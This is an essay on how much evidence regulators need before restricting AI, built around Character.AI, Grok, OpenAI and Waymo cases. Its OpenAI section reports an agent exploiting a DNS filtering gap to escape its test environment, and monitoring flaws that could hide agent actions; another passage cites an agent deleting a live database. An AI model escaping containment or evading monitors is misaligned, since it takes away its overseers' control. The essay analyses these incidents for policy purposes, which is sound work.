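Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that insisting on strong evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to obtain. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company worked on fixing the chatbot but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and a good record can create false confidence. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. (Nine clean flights can't rule out a failure rate of one in four.)

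They also warn that calls for more evidence can be a tactic for delaying regulation. The tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used it for years by emphasising scientific uncertainty, and technology companies now fund or employ many AI researchers.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with a system, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks, monitor use and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to adopt process regulation, which produces the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including protecting whistleblowers and letting courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors.

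Critics object that these measures would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. They add that if the resulting information persuades a government to impose stricter rules, evidence-based policy will have worked as intended.

Both replies are reasonable, but the distinction is not sharp. A rule that requires an independent risk assessment before release is a process rule, but if the assessment takes three months, the rule also keeps the product off the market for that long. The historical comparison is also selective, because the alarm over tobacco proved justified, and a fair test would include false alarms.

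Casper and colleagues direct part of their criticism at Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who argued in 2024 that "highly committal" AI policy should meet a high standard of evidence. They find that article's proposals too vague and object that it didn't disclose some of its authors' ties to companies. But policymakers can set a high standard for the most drastic measures and still require reporting with much less justification, and Bommasani and the others also supported monitoring and incident reporting.

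*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similar middle course. Medicine can often rely on randomised trials, but the report describes the science of AI as too immature for such a narrow standard of evidence. It also accepts other systematic analysis, and recommends policies that generate more evidence to inform later decisions. A regulator following this advice could require the hospitals to count dangerous prescriptions now and decide later whether the agent needs a stricter limit.

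### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more reluctant to restrict AI on the basis of predicted harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should focus on resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Railway's 48-hour period for undoing a deletion is a small example. It makes an agent's deletion of a database much less harmful, though no less likely. If an undo period cut the harm per failure by a factor of 100, the acceptable failure rate would be 100 times higher.

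Narayanan and Kapoor also reject applying the kind of cost-benefit calculation used above to AI catastrophes. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from many past accidents, but no similar record exists for AI catastrophes, and experts' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. It can also be unclear whether a restriction would make a catastrophe more or less likely. These are good reasons to distrust any precise figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe. They are much weaker objections to calculations about wrong refunds or prescriptions, which people can count.

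They also object that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that an intervention is harder to justify when it responds to anticipated harm, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. US export controls on encryption software show the danger of such interventions. The government feared that encryption would help criminals, but it later relaxed the controls, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

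Suspending a refund agent after auditors find hundreds of wrong payments would have none of these features, provided the regulator followed its usual procedures. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against the harms that generative AI causes today. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, transparency and whistleblower protection, and in the later essay they accept that restricting access to advanced systems may help in the short run.

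Resilience also takes time to build. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it spreads quickly, hospitals and small companies may adopt powerful agents before they have adequate backups or staff who know how to respond. A temporary restriction could then give them time to prepare.

The PocketOS case also casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that a system will have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. Nobody at PocketOS chose to let its agent delete live data. The expectation may still hold when a company deliberately chooses what to trust a system with.

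### Precaution has risks too

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for acting before the evidence is complete. Sunstein (2003) compares several versions of it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 goes further by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

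Sunstein objects that the strong version gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk. If a regulator must prevent any possible harm, it can't allow the prescribing agent, which may order a dangerous dose. But it can't ban the agent either, because the doctors who replace it may make more mistakes. The principle seems helpful only when people overlook one of these risks. They may do so because losses feel worse than missed gains, or because a dramatic failure, such as an agent deleting a database in nine seconds, comes to mind more easily than the hours of work that agents save.

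This is a strong objection to the Wingspread version but not to every early restriction. Sunstein himself says that even a low risk can justify regulation and compares precaution to insurance. The calculation for the hospitals is consistent with his view, as long as it includes the errors doctors would make without the agent.

The decision is harder when nobody can estimate the probabilities. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that regulators can reasonably follow a "maximin" strategy if a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. Under that strategy, they choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which could justify restricting AI even when the costs and benefits are uncertain.

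*'We simply do not know'* examines Knightian uncertainty, in which people can describe the possible outcomes but can't give their probabilities. One rule for such cases is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. According to the summary in The Living Library's *Knightian Uncertainty*, maximin has serious problems if removing the worst case would create large risks and costs or sacrifice large benefits. For example, the worst outcome of using an AI system to read scans might be a missed cancer, but in a region with no radiologists, banning the system could have the same worst outcome. Maximin is more useful when only one option could lead to catastrophe.

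Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that weaker versions of the precautionary principle can coexist with a principle that favours innovation, provided regulators account for the losses from wrongly blocking a useful technology. Kaivanto describes a "wait-and-monitor" range between the clear cases for banning a system and the clear cases for allowing it. In that range, a regulator can let companies try a product in a sandbox, a controlled setting where both sides learn about its downsides before making a larger commitment. The hospitals' supervised trial would serve the same purpose.

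### Who should carry the burden of proof?

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence can't settle the question. After 100,000 uses without a failure, the prescribing agent's failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 30 in a million, so neither the regulator nor the developer can show whether it is above or below one in a million. If the regulator has to show that it is above, the agent will stay in use, but if the developer has to show that it is below, the hospitals will have to stop using the agent.

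The developer would need 3 million uses without a dangerous error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million. The regulator might need only one dangerous error to argue that the rate is higher. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing an error within the first 50,000 uses would be less than 5%, so an error that early would be good evidence of a higher rate. But the regulator can make this argument only if it knows how many times the system has been used, and the hospitals or the developer hold that number.

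The burden of proof should therefore depend partly on who holds the data. If a developer won't reveal whether an error occurred over a total of 50,000 uses or 50 million, the regulator could reasonably assume 50,000, which implies the higher error rate. The developer could easily correct this assumption by releasing its records. If regulators didn't make such assumptions, a company could avoid restrictions by withholding the number.

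The records also need to distinguish between types of mistake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, by Salako and Muhammad (2026), examines software that decides when a driverless car's safety system should step in. In their example, the software makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions. Two are unnecessary interventions and two are failures to intervene, but a crude log might show only that there were four mistakes. They find that even a cautious analysis of such a log can make the software look more reliable than it is. A hospital should likewise record whether its agent delayed a prescription or ordered a dangerous dose.

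Regulators should judge a company more harshly for failing to look for errors than for finding them in a thorough search, because penalising companies for the errors they find would discourage them from looking.

The developer won't always have the relevant records. A retailer knows how many refunds its AI agent paid, and its supplier knows when it changed the model, but the developer of a downloadable model may know neither. Each company should have to produce the records it holds. A small hospital, for example, shouldn't have to prove something that only its supplier could know.

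The severity of the harm also matters. It seems fair to let an agent make payments that a bank can reverse until a regulator shows that it fails too often. If an error could kill someone, the developer should have to justify unsupervised use first. But developers must be able to meet the standard. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that a general-purpose model will avoid specific harmful behaviour. A law that demanded proof of no serious harm would therefore amount to a ban.

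In 2025, several developers voluntarily added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They acted without proof that the danger was real, but they set the thresholds for adding safeguards and judged whether their own test results met them.

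## What evidence have actual restrictions rested on?

The hospitals using the prescribing agent could at least count its uses and errors. The people who imposed four real restrictions in late 2025 and 2026 had much less evidence, or had good figures that measured something else. Character.AI and Grok are generative products in public use, while OpenAI's pause concerned models in training and internal use. Waymo's driverless cars are not a generative system, but the company publishes how far they drive, so this is the only one of the four cases in which exposure is well measured.

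### Character.AI and teenagers

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, many of them created by other users. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose "open-ended" chats by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. Some teenage users had died, including a 14-year-old boy in Florida. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, he had fallen in love with a chatbot and spent days confiding in it. He became despondent after his mother took away his phone as a punishment, and she later saw his state as a mix of withdrawal and grief.

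A parent's account and a chat log can be good evidence of what happened to one child, but not of how common such harm is. Suppose that one teenager in 10,000 dies by suicide each year and that a chatbot has a million teenage users. About 100 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, so a few such deaths among users don't establish that it raises the risk. If the chatbot did cause ten more deaths a year, they would probably be hard to detect in the total, because a count of 100 easily varies by ten from year to year.

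Surveys from the time measured exposure rather than harm. K-12 Dive cites one in which a third of teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, including role-play and emotional support. With that many users, even a very small risk could affect many people.

Acting without knowing the rate of harm still seems reasonable here, because the possible harm was a child's death and the company was withdrawing one form of entertainment. But the limit also had risks. KQED reports that a UC Berkeley bioethics professor warned that teenagers might harm themselves when they lost their chatbots, and asked the state for a public service announcement. This concern was serious because the Florida boy's distress had followed a loss of access. Character.AI reduced access gradually. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* describes an initial cap of two hours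 a day that would shrink over the following weeks, with videos, stories and streams to replace the chats.

The age limit only partly addresses the failure, because it ends many harmless conversations and does nothing for a vulnerable 19-year-old. It also depends on the company knowing who is under 18. Character.AI planned to combine its own age-estimating model with outside services. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) notes questions about that process, although child-safety advocates praised the decision. A 15-year-old who passes as an adult may have less protection than before, because the company will no longer treat her as a teenager.

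Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms that Character.AI's limit on under-18s took effect on 25 November. It is much harder to find out whether the limit prevented any harm, because every under-18 was due to lose access by the same date, which left no similar group to compare them with. Character.AI could have created one by cutting teenagers off in random order, a few weeks apart. It can still restore the chats, but it can no longer run that comparison. Its logs also no longer show what happens to teenagers who have moved to another chatbot.

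### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Grok's failure was far easier to see. In late December 2025, xAI's chatbot began replying to posts on the social network X with sexualised images of real people who had not consented, some of them reportedly minors. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed the next day. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) calls them the first countries to do so.

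The harm to the person in the picture begins when someone makes and posts it, and these images were public, so nobody had to infer what happened after a conversation ended, as people had to with Character.AI. Atherton lists the episode as a single entry in the AI Incident Database, Incident 1329.

A regulator with a good enough collection of Grok's replies could have estimated within days how many sexualised images of real people Grok was posting. Suppose it drew 1,000 of Grok's public images at random and found that 100 sexualised a real person. The estimated share would be 10%, give or take about two percentage points. If Grok were posting 50,000 images a day, around 5,000 of them would be sexualised images of real people. The estimate would leave out images people made privately.

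But the two governments probably did not need the number. A count would show how urgent the problem was and whether a fix had worked. It would not change the decision much when some of the images showed children, because no government is likely to accept even a low rate of such images.

The blocks were much wider than the failure, since they also stopped people from using Grok for translation or homework. xAI could have disabled only the editing of photographs of real people. But a national regulator can't change a foreign company's software, so a block may be its only tool, and it works mainly by putting pressure on the company. RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that Grok responded by restricting image generation and editing to paying subscribers. That would let fewer people make such images, and perhaps make those people easier to trace, but a subscriber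 could presumably still ask for the same picture.

Access returned quickly. The Jakarta Post (2026) reports that Malaysia lifted its block after nearly two weeks. RTHK has Indonesia following at the start of February, about three weeks after its block began, although ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) puts all three countries' decisions in late January. The terms were mostly promises:

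| Country | What the company promised | What the government kept in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | "Additional preventive and security measures" | Close monitoring |
| Indonesia | "Layered" measures against misuse | Continuous checks, and another suspension if it found violations |
| Philippines | "Total exclusion of pornographic content", as The News reports | Close monitoring |

These promises are hard to enforce because none contains a number, and a tool that produces a great many images will probably let some bad ones through. Nobody knows how many violations would trigger a new suspension, and if one is enough, Indonesia may have to suspend Grok again within days. "Total exclusion" is also impossible to demonstrate. By the rule of three, a regulator who made 3,000 varied attempts and got no forbidden image could conclude only that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts of that kind succeed,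 and determined users would think of other kinds. A more useful condition would have set a maximum success rate for attempts to get forbidden images, measured by a test that the regulator runs and regularly changes, and a deadline for removing images that get through.

The blocks probably prevented little evidence from being gathered, because Grok stayed available in other countries and the EU opened an investigation in late January. The governments could also easily lift the blocks, but the people pictured could not undo the images.

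### OpenAI's pause in training

OpenAI announced on 25 September 2026 that it had paused training of its latest models. The Chinese news site Qianlong reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the pause also covered evaluations and any internal runs in which those models used tools, while ChatGPT and OpenAI's API ran as normal.

The immediate cause of OpenAI's training pause was a new incident, although the timing makes the pause look like a response to the search of old logs. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, notes that the announcement came hours after OpenAI said it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on US government websites over the summer. The incident happened on 20 September, when an agent on an information-gathering task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and used it to reach a public chatbot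 outside its test environment. According to Qianlong, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it within another three.

OpenAI knew which route the agent had taken and how quickly staff had responded, but not how many other routes existed or what the unfinished log review would find. The fast alert was encouraging after the slow response to the Hugging Face intrusion, but one success is weak evidence of how often the monitor catches escapes, because even a monitor that missed two in three would catch some of them promptly.

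More worryingly, the training process already penalised this kind of escape, and the agent did it anyway. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task.

This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. The company had stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. OpenAI's statement at the time, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cited early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. In September, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that only OpenAI could judge.

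Training resumed on 1 October, six days after the announcement. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had tightened its security, barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web uses, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody had realised the flaw was a security problem, and no new version had been released.

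This restriction clearly produced knowledge, some of it useful to people with no connection to OpenAI. The company could have attacked its own defences without pausing, but the pause meant that its most capable models were not training behind those defences while it looked for weaknesses.

Banning internet access is a suitable response to the September failure if agents cannot get around the ban, but the agent in September got around the network restrictions it was under. The ban also would not prevent an agent from interfering with OpenAI's internal systems.

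Outsiders could not examine the new safeguards before training restarted, because OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, 22 days later. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses from their earlier review of its internal monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The log review was also still under way. Restarting before it finished is defensible if the new safeguards would contain any failure found in the logs. If the review finds a different kind of failure, OpenAI may have to stop again, as it has said it expects to.

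### Waymo on California's freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways. It cited two events. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. In the terms used for the refund agent, these events were hazards, not incidents.

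Waymo's pause in freeway rides rested on repeated failures. In April, its cars in the Phoenix area drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides that month, recalled the software of 3,871 cars in June and gradually brought the rides back from late July. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, explains that a car might fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

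The November entries happened after those repairs. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV's reasoning that the "recurring incursions" were into zones where construction workers were present. A failure that recurs after a repair is much stronger evidence than another failure from an unrepaired fault, because it shows the company had not fully understood or fixed the problem.

By Waymo's own analysis, however, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes. Together, these figures imply that Waymo's cars had about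 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8.

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurers' research body, points the same way. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. That is a reason to doubt the exact 68% figure, but an error would have to be about threefold to erase the difference.

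The DMV and Waymo can both be right, partly because a crash count leaves out any car that enters a closure without hitting anyone, even if it narrowly misses. The June recall and the Burlingame event account for 16 entries without a collision. If each entry were an independent trial, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as 17%. The entries are weaker evidence than 16 independent trials, because they happened on only four days and several cars made the same mistake in the same place.

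An average also hides rare events. Suppose that one in 10,000 of Waymo's 270 million miles, or 27,000 miles, passes an active freeway closure, and that on those miles its cars injure people at 100 times the human rate.

| | Miles | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere else | about 270 million | 185 |
| Past freeway closures (invented) | 27,000 | 10 |
| Total | about 270 million | 195 |
| Human drivers over the same distance | about 270 million | 1,026 |

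If a fault made Waymo's cars extremely dangerous to road workers, their overall advantage over human drivers would fall only from 82% to 81%. Nothing suggests that the cars are anywhere near that bad at road closures, but the average can't rule it out. The average also combines miles driven on old and new software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the cars and their software make it hard to draw definite conclusions from past miles.

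Waymo calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Human drivers enter closed lanes too, and if they did so as often as Waymo's cars, the case for singling out Waymo would be weaker. A restriction could also injure people by moving passengers into ordinary cars. Waymo's figures imply roughly three more injury crashes for every million miles moved. That would be a strong argument against taking its cars off the road altogether, but it is a weaker one against this limit, because Waymo can still take passengers by city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. The company also began carrying passengers on California's freeways only in November 2025, so its crash figures probably come mostly from other roads.

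The DMV's ban on all freeway driving was wider than the failure, but probably about as narrow as the DMV could make it and still be sure of preventing a repeat. A ban on driving only in construction zones would have relied on the cars to recognise those zones, which was the ability in question. Waymo might load planned closures into its maps in advance, which could have helped in Phoenix, where the cars entered pre-planned work zones. But this wouldn't cover an emergency closure or a police officer slowing traffic. Waymo went further than the ban and paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority.

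Waymo can still collect the missing evidence under the restriction, because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Before the DMV lifts the restriction, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the DMV has set no timetable. The number of closures the cars encounter matters more than the miles they drive, since another ten million miles of open road would show very little. Waymo would need to pass about 3,000 closures without an error to show that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. If the test cars encountered a total of 100 closures a day, that would take a month. For the result to be valid, the specialists would have to record every time they had to take over, and Waymo would have to count each of those as a failure.

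### How the four compare

| | Character.AI | Grok | OpenAI | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The company, facing lawsuits | National governments | The company | A state regulator |
| Evidence that day | Individual deaths | Public images | One contained escape, and a log review in progress | Repeated errors after a repair |
| Rate of the failure | Unknown | Possible to estimate from public posts | Unknown | Unknown per closure, though the crash rate is known |
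| Fit | Loose: covers harmless chats, leaves out adults | Loose: covers the whole chatbot | Close, if the internet bar holds | Fairly close |
| Way back | Other features replace the chats | Promises, after two to three weeks | The company's own confidence, after six days | Proof to the DMV, with no date |

None of the decisions rested on an estimate of how often the failure happens. Without guessing that rate, the decision-makers could have made little use of the cost-benefit rule that suited the hospitals. They had proof or strong suspicion that a failure could happen, and they judged how bad it would be. That seems enough to justify a narrow or short limit. It seems less adequate for Character.AI's limit, which has no planned end and covers every teenager on the service.

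The evidence for ending the restrictions was mostly weaker than the evidence for starting them. Indonesia and Malaysia imposed restrictions because of images that anyone could see, and lifted them after assurances from the company responsible. OpenAI stopped because of an escape it could describe in detail, and restarted on the basis of safeguards that outsiders first heard about three weeks later. Only the DMV has asked the company it restricted to show someone else that the fault is gone, but it has not said publicly how many closures Waymo's cars must pass.
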